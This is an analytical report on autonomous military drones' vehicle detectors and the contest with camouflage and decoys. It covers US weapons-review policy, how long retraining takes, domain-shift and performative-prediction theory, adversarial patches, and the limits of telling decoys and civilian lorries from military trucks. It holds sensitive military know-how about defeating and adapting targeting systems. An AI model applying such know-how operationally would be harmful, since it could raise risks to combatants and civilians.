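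The directive requires realistic tests against enemies who adapt, and its definition of failure includes those caused by decoys. When a weapon changes after its first operational tests, testers must confirm that "critical safety features have not been degraded". They should use automated tools, such as simulations, whenever feasible. They must also confirm that the algorithms can be "rapidly reprogrammed on new input data", so the ability to retrain quickly is itself a requirement.

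Some weapons that select their own targets also need approval from three senior officials before formal development, and again before the military puts them into use. A modified version must go through both reviews again if the changes take it outside the earlier approval. Relevant changes include those to the algorithms, the intended targets and the expected enemy countermeasures.

The directive gives no numerical limit, so the wording of the earlier approval probably determines whether retraining on striped trucks would require new reviews. If officials had approved a drone for use against vehicles with "nets and camouflage paint", that approval might cover stripes. Broad wording saves time, but it can also cover changes that nobody has examined.

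Several kinds of weapon are exempt from the senior reviews, including drones that lock onto a target chosen by their operator and operator-supervised interceptors that defend a base from drones. These weapons still need retesting after changes. A drone that searches for trucks far behind the front and attacks them by itself would need senior approval, although the deputy secretary of defense can waive this in urgent cases.

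The 2023 version of the directive may already have been replaced. The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), dated 5 June, ordered the department to update it within 90 days, by 3 September, and to review it every year after that. There is no clear public sign that the department has issued the new version.

In a letter to the defence secretary, Gallego (2026), a Democratic senator from Arizona, asked how the department would reduce the risks if its revised autonomous weapons policy sped up fielding, shortened testing or limited human judgement over the use of force. Gallego was also concerned about the short time allowed for the revision, according to DefenseScoop's *Lawmaker questions Pentagon's plan to revise autonomous weapons policy* (2026).

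Other recent US policies aim to shorten approvals. A department-wide software instruction connects operational evaluations to the automated systems that build and deliver updates, according to ExecutiveGov's *DOW CIO Issues Accelerated Mission Software Policy*. Developers could then automatically test each new version of a detector on civilian vehicles and old disguises. This would save days, but only if they had already collected the test images.

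The department, now calling itself the Department of War, has gone further with weapons against drones. The St. Kitts Nevis Observer's *Department of War Accelerates Counter-UAS Employment to Defend American Airspace Sovereignty* reproduces its announcement of a memo on these weapons. Under the memo, the armed services will not repeat a safety review for the same system, configuration and use unless a material change creates a new risk. The announcement does not specify whether a retrained detector counts as a material change. If an official has not acted on a request within 30 days, the applicant is to notify the defence secretary's office. In *Hegseth issues ‘corrected copy’ of recently unveiled counter-drone guidance*, Vincent (2026) reported in November that the defence secretary had reissued what is probably the same memo.

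The Government Accountability Office, which audits the US government for Congress, surveyed officials from ten military AI projects, including some that identify targets. Officials from three of the projects did not know whether anyone would continuously monitor their systems after deployment, according to KJZZ's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026). Some of the projects were still at an early stage, which may partly explain the uncertainty. The Pentagon's guidelines encourage continuous monitoring, and without it, developers may not learn that a new disguise has made their detector less reliable. The office that helps to teach the guidelines was also short of staff, with only three of its ten authorised posts filled by February.

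### Legal reviews of systems that keep learning

Directive 3000.09 requires a legal review both when the military acquires a weapon and when it modifies one. The review must cover all applicable law, especially the law of war. Article 36 of the 1977 Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions requires countries that have joined the protocol, including Russia and Ukraine, to determine whether a new weapon would be unlawful in some or all circumstances. The article does not specify how much a weapon's software must change before the weapon counts as new.

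Legal review of retrained models is manageable when developers release numbered versions. Lawyers can examine the test results for version 12, including how often it flags civilian trucks, and those results remain valid as long as the drones use version 12 in similar conditions. If version 13 flags five times as many civilian trucks, the lawyers have a clear reason to review the model again, even if the drone itself is unchanged.

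A drone that adjusted its own parameters during missions would be much harder to review. The detector it used to attack a truck on Friday could differ from the one lawyers had assessed on Monday, and two drones of the same model could soon behave differently. The other side could also influence what the drones learned by placing decoys along their routes. Because the directive requires changes to be tested, such a drone probably could not use newly learned parameters until someone had tested them.

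Developers can avoid most of this difficulty by keeping the parameters fixed during missions and retraining on the ground. Lawyers and testers could then agree in advance which changes need no full review. For example, developers might be allowed to add pictures of new paint as long as the classes stayed the same, the false alarm rate on civilian vehicles stayed below 1%, and the model's score on each earlier disguise fell by no more than two points. An update that broke any of these limits would go back to the lawyers.

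### How long an update takes

The delay between noticing a new disguise and using a retrained detector can be estimated roughly as

delay = examples needed ÷ examples collected per day + days to train, test and deliver

Suppose developers need 2,000 examples, consistent with Todd Humphreys's estimate to RFE/RL that thousands are needed. If they collect and label 200 a day and need five more days for everything else, the delay is 15 days. If the other side repaints its trucks every 30 days, developers will be using the old detector against the new paint half of the time. If synthetic images reduce the number of real examples needed to 200, the delay falls to six days, a fifth of the time between repaintings.

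Suppose the old detector finds 40% of the newly painted trucks and the retrained one finds 80%. Averaged over the 30 days between repaintings, drones would find 60% of the trucks with a 15-day delay and 72% with a six-day delay. If the other side repainted every 10 days instead, the 15-day update would arrive after the paint had changed again, while the six-day update would be useful for four days.

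The best way to save time depends on which part of the process is slowest.

| | 2,000 examples needed | 200 examples needed |
|---|---|---|
| 200 a day, plus 5 days | 15 days | 6 days |
| 400 a day, plus 5 days | 10 days | 5.5 days |
| 200 a day, plus 2.5 days | 12.5 days | 3.5 days |

Collecting examples faster helps most when developers need 2,000 of them. If they need only 200, it saves just half a day, and faster testing and delivery matter more. The tests on civilian vehicles may be the slowest part of the remaining work, which makes them tempting to cut. Automating them, or collecting the civilian footage in advance, saves time without the risk of cutting them.

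Approval can take longer than all the technical work. The US counter-drone memo says legal reviews should generally take no more than 10 days once the lawyers have the information they need. A 10-day review after testing would extend the first delay from 15 days to 25 and the second from six days to 16. With the 25-day delay, drones would find only 47% of the repainted trucks over the month, barely more than with no update. Agreeing on limits in advance would avoid most of this wait.

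Labelling can also delay the process. At 30 seconds per frame, one person can label 200 frames in less than two hours. If each frame took an hour, as with the detailed outlines that Luo and colleagues describe, the same 200 frames would take 25 people an eight-hour day.

The formula measures the delay from when someone notices the new disguise, which may be days after the first painted truck appears. It also treats the number of examples per day as constant, although few trucks may have the new paint at first and the old detector will miss many of those that do. This lengthens the delay, but a disguise does less harm when only a few trucks use it.

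Developers could release a first update after six days, using 200 examples, and a second after 15 days, using 2,000, rather than wait for the full set. If the first update detected 60% of the painted trucks and the second 80%, the average detection rate over the month would be 66%, compared with 60% for a single update on day 15. The extra update would require another round of testing and delivery, and would add another risk of releasing a faulty version.

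There is little public evidence on how long model updates take in this war, and it is not known how often Russian units repaint their trucks. The tyres placed on Russian aircraft suggest that updates can be slow. About 13 months after the tyres first appeared, Schuyler Moore of US Central Command still described them as a difficulty for many computer vision models. Moore may have been referring to models that nobody had tried to update, so the 13 months are not a measured retraining time. Even so, a countermeasure can remain effective long after it becomes public if nobody retrains the affected models.

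## What retraining can and cannot guarantee

Tests on a retrained detector show how well it finds the disguises in the test images. Developers also want to know how well it will find disguises that nobody has filmed yet. There are some mathematical guarantees, but those that extend further into the future require more assumptions, and an opponent can deliberately violate many of those assumptions.

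### What a perfect test score shows

If a retrained detector finds all 300 trucks in a test, the developers can say with 95% confidence that its miss rate is below about 1%, as long as the misses are independent. The calculation is the same as for the 300 civilian trucks earlier.

Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995), in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, recommended a shortcut to surgeons for calculating the upper limit on the risk of a complication they had not yet seen. If nothing has gone wrong in n cases, and n is more than 30, the limit is about 3/n. To get the limit on its miss rate down to 0.1%, a detector would have to find 3,000 trucks in a row. A single miss among 300 trucks raises the limit from 1% to about 1.6%.

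The calculation works for any detector, provided the developers didn't pick it for its score on the same trucks. Suppose they train 20 versions, each with a true miss rate of 1%. Each version has about a 5% chance of a perfect score, and if their errors are unrelated, there is a 63% chance that at least one gets a perfect score despite being no better than the others.

The guarantee also covers only trucks drawn from the same population as the test set. If 270 of the 300 trucks were plain and 30 had stripes, the limit for striped trucks alone is 9.5%. If the other side then paints stripes on every truck, the 9.5% limit applies instead of the 1% limit. If it switches to nets, which were not in the test, the test provides no limit. *An introduction to domain adaptation and transfer learning* (2018) explains that standard guarantees rest on Hoeffding's inequality, which limits how far the average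 of a random sample is likely to stray from the true average, and that this inequality does not apply when the sample comes from a different setting.

### A limit for footage from a new setting

Ben-David, Blitzer and colleagues (2009), in *A theory of learning from different domains*, proved a limit that does allow for a distribution shift. It applies to models that answer a yes-or-no question, such as whether a picture shows a military truck. Leaving out a correction for the limited number of pictures, it is

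error on new footage ≤ error on old footage + ½ × divergence + error of the best joint model

Developers can measure the error on old footage with the labels they already have. The divergence compares the old and new footage by how often two models of the same type as the detector disagree on each. Half the divergence is the largest difference between those two disagreement rates for any pair of such models. The best joint model is the single model with the lowest combined error, which is the sum of its error rates on the old and new footage.

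Suppose the detector is wrong on 5% of old pictures, half the divergence is 10 percentage points, and the best joint model is wrong on 1% of old pictures and 3% of new ones. The limit is then 5 + 10 + 4, or 19%.

Whenever the detector and the joint model disagree, one of them is wrong, so they can disagree on at most 6% of old pictures (5 + 1). On new footage, the disagreement rate can be at most 10 percentage points higher, or 16%. The detector can be wrong about a new picture only if it disagrees with the joint model or if the joint model is wrong too. The second case adds at most 3 points, so the detector can be wrong on at most 19% of new pictures.

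Developers can estimate the divergence without labels by training a model to tell old pictures from new ones. The better it does, the larger the divergence. A conspicuous disguise makes the new pictures easy to tell apart, so the limit is weak against it. For example, a model that flags only striped pictures and a model that flags nothing never disagree on the old footage, which has no stripes, but they disagree on every striped picture. If one new picture in ten shows stripes, half the divergence is at least 10 points. If every new picture does, it is 100 points and the limit exceeds 100%, so the formula guarantees nothing, although the detector may still find most striped trucks.

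Finding the error of the best joint model requires labels from the new setting. Suppose 40% of the old pictures show trucks, all of them real, and the new footage looks exactly the same, so the divergence is zero. If the trucks in the new footage are real too, one model can classify both sets correctly. But if half of them are perfect dummies, a model that labels the apparent trucks "truck" is wrong about 20% of the new pictures, and one that labels them "no truck" is wrong about 20% of the new pictures and 40% of the old ones. The best joint error is therefore at least 20%, although the unlabelled pictures are the same in both cases.

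Some training methods try to reduce the divergence between old and new footage by making the two look alike to the model. *A survey on domain adaptation theory* (2020) notes that this may not be enough when no single model does well on both.

Labelled frames from the new setting reduce the dependence on both unknowns. If new frames carry a share w of the weight in retraining, the weighted error differs from the error on new footage by at most

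(1 − w) × (½ × divergence + error of the best joint model)

With the values of 10 and 4 points above, the difference is at most 10.5 points when new frames carry a quarter of the weight and 3.5 points when they carry three quarters. Giving new frames more weight is not always better, because the result then depends more on a small number of new labels. Ben-David and colleagues show that the best weight depends on the divergence and on the amount of data from each setting.

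### When the other side reacts to the detector

Ben-David's limit takes the new footage as given. In this contest the footage partly depends on the detector, because crews presumably choose paint that they hope will defeat it. Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues (2020), in *Performative Prediction*, studied what happens when a model changes the data it will meet and developers keep retraining it on the result. They proved that retraining settles on a single model if

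sensitivity < γ / β

The sensitivity is how far the data can move when the model's parameters change by one unit. γ measures how sharply the error curves upward as the parameters move away from their best values, and β is how quickly the slope of the error can change when the data or the parameters change. For squared error, the simplest common measure, γ and β are equal, so retraining settles as long as the data move less than the model did.

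Suppose a simplified detector has one parameter, the truck brightness it is tuned to detect, on a scale where 0 is medium grey. Crews respond by painting their trucks to a brightness of 10 + k × that parameter. If k is negative, they paint their trucks darker when the detector is tuned to lighter ones. Developers then retrain the detector, which sets the parameter to the trucks' new brightness.

| Retraining | k = −0.5 | k = −1 | k = −1.2 |
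|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| 1 | 5 | 0 | −2 |
| 2 | 7.5 | 10 | 12.4 |
| 3 | 6.25 | 0 | −4.9 |
| 4 | 6.9 | 10 | 15.9 |
| 5 | 6.6 | 0 | −9.0 |
| Eventually | Settles at 6.67 | Alternates for ever | Swings grow without limit |

In each case, retraining would change nothing at one value, 10 / (1 − k). Every round multiplies the difference from that value by k. When k is −0.5 the distance halves, at −1 it stays the same, and at −1.2 it grows by a fifth. Real paint can't get lighter than white, so the swings would stop growing. If the scale ended at 20, the last column would eventually alternate between 20 and −14.

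Keeping old footage can reduce the swings. If developers retrain on the last two rounds together, the parameter becomes the average of the two brightness values. With k = −1.2, brightness then runs 10, −2, 5.2, 8.1, 2.0, 3.9, 6.4 and eventually settles near 4.5. *Tight Lower Bounds and Improved Convergence in Performative Prediction* (2024) also describes cases where using earlier data improves convergence.

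Perdomo and colleagues also simulated a bank that repeatedly retrained a credit model while loan applicants adjusted details such as their number of credit lines. The model settled within a few rounds when applicants reacted weakly and failed to settle when they reacted strongly. In another example, the data flip from one extreme to the other when the model's parameter passes a half, and no stable value exists. Painting trucks may resemble this example more than the smooth toy case, since a crew usually either paints a truck or doesn't.

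The theorem is hard to apply to a real detector. It assumes that the error has a single bowl-shaped minimum as the parameters vary, which is not true of neural networks. *Performative Prediction with Neural Networks* (2023) replaces this assumption with conditions on the model's predictions, but someone would still have to measure how strongly crews react. *Performative Prediction* (Hardt and Mendler-Dünner, 2023), a survey of the field, points out that the basic theory also assumes the same model always draws the same reaction. Crews who have already bought nets, or have learned from their losses, may react differently the second time.

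### Why a stable point can be a bad one

Even if retraining settles on one detector, another might have done better. Suppose developers can choose between detectors A and B, and crews think a net is worth the work only if it lowers their chance of being found by more than 15 percentage points.

| | Plain trucks found | Trucks under nets found | Crews use nets? | Found in practice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
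| Detector A | 90% | 50% | Yes | 50% |
| Detector B | 60% | 48% | No | 60% |

When detector A is in use, crews put nets on every truck. Developers who test both detectors on current footage find that A detects 50% of trucks and B detects 48%, so they keep A. If they switched to B, nets would lower detection by only 12 points, so crews would stop using them and B would detect 60% of trucks. But the new footage would show trucks without nets, and A detects 90% of those, so routine retraining would lead the developers back to A.

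Of the two detectors, only A is stable and only B is optimal. *Learning In Reverse Causal Strategic Environments With Ramifications on Two Sided Markets* (2024) states that stable and optimal models generally differ. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner compare stable models to echo chambers, because the data collected while such a model is in use never contradict it. Footage of netted trucks can't show the developers that B would make crews give up nets. To find that out, they would have to put B into service or estimate what nets cost the crews.

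Perdomo and colleagues proved, under assumptions similar to the earlier ones, that the distance between a stable model and an optimal one is at most proportional to the sensitivity. A stable detector is therefore probably close to optimal when crews hardly react, but could be far from it when they react strongly.

In the worst case, a stable model has no value. Perdomo (2025), in *Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events*, proved that forecasts can perfectly match the outcomes they cause and still have the largest error of any available model. Suppose any announced probability comes true exactly as stated. A forecaster who always announces 50% turns every outcome into a coin toss and is perfectly calibrated, while one who always announces 100% would be right every time. Perdomo's proof covers predictions that change outcomes, whereas painting a truck changes only how it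 looks. But the proof shows that a detector can be poor even when its confidence scores match the actual share of correct detections.

### Who moves first

In a Stackelberg game, one player, the leader, commits first, and the other, the follower, responds. Brückner and Scheffer (2011) modelled spam filtering this way in *Stackelberg Games for Adversarial Prediction Problems*. The email provider releases a filter, and the spammer studies it and then rewrites the messages. The leader's best choice is the model that does best after the follower has reacted. Perdomo and colleagues call this the optimal model, and Detector B is an example.

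The order can matter a great deal. Suppose one detector relies mainly on colour and another mainly on shape, and crews can either repaint their trucks or put nets over them.

| | Repainted trucks found | Trucks under nets found |
|---|---|---|
| Colour detector | 40% | 80% |
| Shape detector | 80% | 40% |

If developers commit to a detector first and crews can tell which one is in use, the crews choose the disguise that beats it, and drones find 40% of trucks. If the crews commit to a disguise first, developers choose the detector that works best against it, and drones find 80%. If developers secretly give each drone one of the two detectors at random, drones find 60% whichever disguise the crews choose.

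In the war over Ukraine, crews and developers take turns responding to each other. Crews choose their paint when a detector is already in use, and developers retrain the detector when the paint is already on the trucks. The side that can change faster spends more of the time adapted to what the other is using. Developers also have the advantage of seeing the paint on camera, while crews have to infer what the detector misses from which trucks the drones hit, unless they capture a detector. Developers benefit from this advantage only after they release an update.

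Brückner and Scheffer warn against two simpler models of the contest. Minimax assumes that one side's loss is exactly the other's gain. This is often too pessimistic, because a spammer mainly wants to make money, not to maximise the filter's errors. A supply crew likewise wants to deliver its load, and will skip a disguise that takes too long. A Nash equilibrium, in which neither side gains by changing its choice alone, is a safe plan for the developers only if there is just one equilibrium and the opponent acts rationally and knows nothing about the chosen model. The random mix of detectors would lose its value if crews could tell from a drone's markings which detector it carried.

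Researchers use the term strategic classification for cases in which people alter their own data to get a better result from a model, as crews do when they decide a disguise is worth the effort. Developers can improve results in these cases without detecting more disguised trucks, if they make the disguise no longer worth it.

### Does the cycle have to go on for ever?

Todd Humphreys expected crews to change their paint once developers had retrained on it. In the toy case with k = −1, this cycle of repainting and retraining continues forever, but only because each retraining discards what the detector learned before. If developers keep every old disguise in the training set, and the detector learns them all, each disguise works only until the next update. The cycle then ends when crews run out of cheap disguises that the detector has not learned.

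Suppose the defender has 20 disguises, and the drone's recognition model is retrained on each one after it is used. If training on one disguise doesn't help with any other, the contest lasts 20 rounds. If each round also teaches the model to recognize a fifth of the disguises still unused, the contest lasts about eight rounds, and if it teaches the model half of them, about four.

Nobody knows how many camouflage patterns would be new to a drone's detector. Crews can combine paints, nets and branches into hundreds of variants, but a detector trained on the parts separately may treat many of these as the same. New materials add more variants. A pattern that looks familiar to a person also counts as new if it gets past the detector, so the number depends on the model as well as on the camouflage.

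In *Higher-Order Adversarial Patches for Real-Time Object Detectors* (2026), Bayer, Becker and colleagues computed patches that hid people from a YOLOv10 detector, retrained the detector on them, and then computed new patches against the retrained detector. They retrained the detector five times in this way, either keeping all the earlier patches in the training set or using only the latest ones.

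When the researchers used one new patch per round and discarded the old one, patches lowered average precision by about 10 points more than plain grey squares did. When they used three new patches per round and no old ones, each retrained detector did worse against the previous round's patches than the detector before it had. This loss disappeared when they kept the old patches.

Even with old patches kept in the training data, retraining recovered only part of the detection performance lost to new patches, although later detectors were more resistant on average. Bayer and colleagues leave open whether the cycle would eventually settle. They ran only five retrainings, limited by the roughly three and a half hours it took to compute each new patch. An army would need longer than that to repaint its trucks. The attacker in the experiment also had full access to every detector, which a real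 attacker would not have, and the patches existed only in digital images.

### How far training on known attacks covers new ones

In *Adapting to Evolving Adversaries with Regularized Continual Robust Training* (2025), Dai, Cianfarani and colleagues tested coverage more directly by introducing four kinds of attack, one after another, to a model that sorts small photographs into ten classes. The first attack made slight changes across the whole picture, and the second warped the picture by shifting its pixels a little.

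They also tried adding a penalty during training:

total error = error under attack + weight × largest change in the raw scores that an attack can cause

A model whose raw scores hardly move under a known attack has a better chance against an unknown one. This follows from a proven limit on the gap between the model's errors under the two attacks. The limit depends on how far each attack can move the scores. The table shows the share of attacked pictures that the model classified correctly.

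| Training | Original attack | Warping attack |
|---|---|---|
| Original attack only | 69.7% | 2.1% |
| Original attack only, with the penalty | 69.8% | 48.2% |
| Then further training on warping alone | 45.5% | 54.5% |
| The same, with the penalty in both stages | 62.2% | 61.5% |

Without the penalty, training on one attack gave almost no protection against the other. With it, the model correctly classified nearly half of the warped pictures before training on any, and it later lost much less of its protection against the original attack. Accuracy on unaltered pictures fell only slightly, from 91.2% to 89.4%.

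Accuracy was much lower when the attacker could choose the most effective attack for each picture. After all four attacks had appeared, a model trained on only the newest attack in each round got 2.5% of pictures right in this test. The best method that kept training on all known attacks reached 36%. Training a new model on all four together reached 37.4% but took 61 hours. A faster sequence of updates with the penalty reached 34.9% in 27 hours.

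When Dai and colleagues trained models on one attack and let the attacker choose among twelve, no model in their main comparison got more than 8.4% right. The test was harsh because the attacks were computed against the model itself, but it still suggests that a model can get much better at handling the average new attack while remaining weak against the worst one, which an opponent who can experiment will look for.

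Testing a recognition model on variants of known disguises is a poor substitute for testing it on new ones. In *Adversarial Robustness Is Not Zero-Day Generalization*, Zaro (2026) compared the two kinds of test on software that detects attacks on computer networks. With the false alarm rate set at 1%, four types of model caught between 90.9% and 99.7% of altered versions of known attacks, but on average only 22.8% to 76.2% of attacks from families left out of training.

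The percentages do not apply to cameras, but developers could copy the method by leaving every picture of nets out of training, measuring how many netted trucks the detector finds, and then repeating the test for foliage and for stripes. Success on wider, narrower and tilted stripes is evidence only that a detector can handle stripes.

An overall average can hide poor performance on whatever was left out of training, just as it can hide forgotten disguises. *SAGE* (2025), another paper on network attacks, reports that leaving an attack out of training sharply reduced performance on that attack but changed the overall average little.

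Research on images shows similar limits, with some exceptions. *The Unseen Adversaries* (2026) notes that most earlier networks trained to recognise adversarial patches did poorly outside their training conditions. *A Single Set of Adversarial Clothes Breaks Multiple Defense Methods* (2025) reports that one outfit defeated several defences in physical tests. However, *Defending against Patch-Based and Texture-Based Adversarial Attacks with Spectral Decomposition* (2026) describes a defence that raised RF-DETR's average precision against a well-known patch from 73 to 89. It also helped against patches aimed at other classes of object.

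Retraining may handle ordinary camouflage more easily than computed patterns, because nobody has optimized ordinary camouflage to harm the detector. For example, training on black bars helped TNO's detector with nets and foliage but made it worse with multispectral covers.

No result of this kind guarantees that a detector will recognize a disguise nobody has tried. The certificates for patches described earlier cover patterns that don't exist yet, but only on a patch of limited size. Recognizing disguised military vehicles is also useful only if civilian vehicles still score low, so more training may not overcome a disguise that makes a military truck look like a civilian one.

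### When two objects give the same image

If decoys and real trucks produce exactly the same pixels, a detector gives them the same score and reports the same share of each. With 100 real trucks and 300 perfect decoys on the road, a detector that reports all of them has a precision of 25%. If it reports half of them at random, it finds on average 50 trucks and 150 decoys, and precision is still 25%. Raising the threshold, adding training images or using a larger model can't change this.

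Zaro ran into the same limit while preparing the data. Some network records had identical contents but different labels, and Zaro deleted them because no detector could have classified them all correctly.

Most decoys are imperfect, and the variation divergence, a measure that Ben-David and colleagues use, gives the limit on how well any detector can tell them from real trucks. Half of this divergence is the largest possible gap, from 0 to 1, between the share of real trucks and the share of decoys that any rule reports. If that gap is 0.3, a detector that finds 70% of real trucks must also report at least 40% of decoys. If it is zero, every detector reports the same share of both.

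The image a camera records limits how well a detector can tell objects apart. Flying lower or adding a second sensor can reveal differences that a given image doesn't show, but retraining on the same kind of image can only bring the detector closer to the limit.

Retraining on correct labels can even leave a side worse off. With the usual ways of measuring error, training pushes the score for a set of identical images towards the share of them that are real. If analysts correctly label 300 perfect decoys and 100 real trucks, the score for all 400 moves towards 0.25. A detector with a threshold of 0.5 then discards all of them, so the decoys hide the real trucks.

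The same arithmetic applies when an army carries supplies in ordinary commercial lorries. If 50 military lorries share a road with 950 civilian ones that look identical from the air, 5% of the lorries are military. A detector that sees only the lorries can't do better than 5% precision, and a drone that attacked the lorries the detector reported would hit about 19 civilian lorries for every military one.
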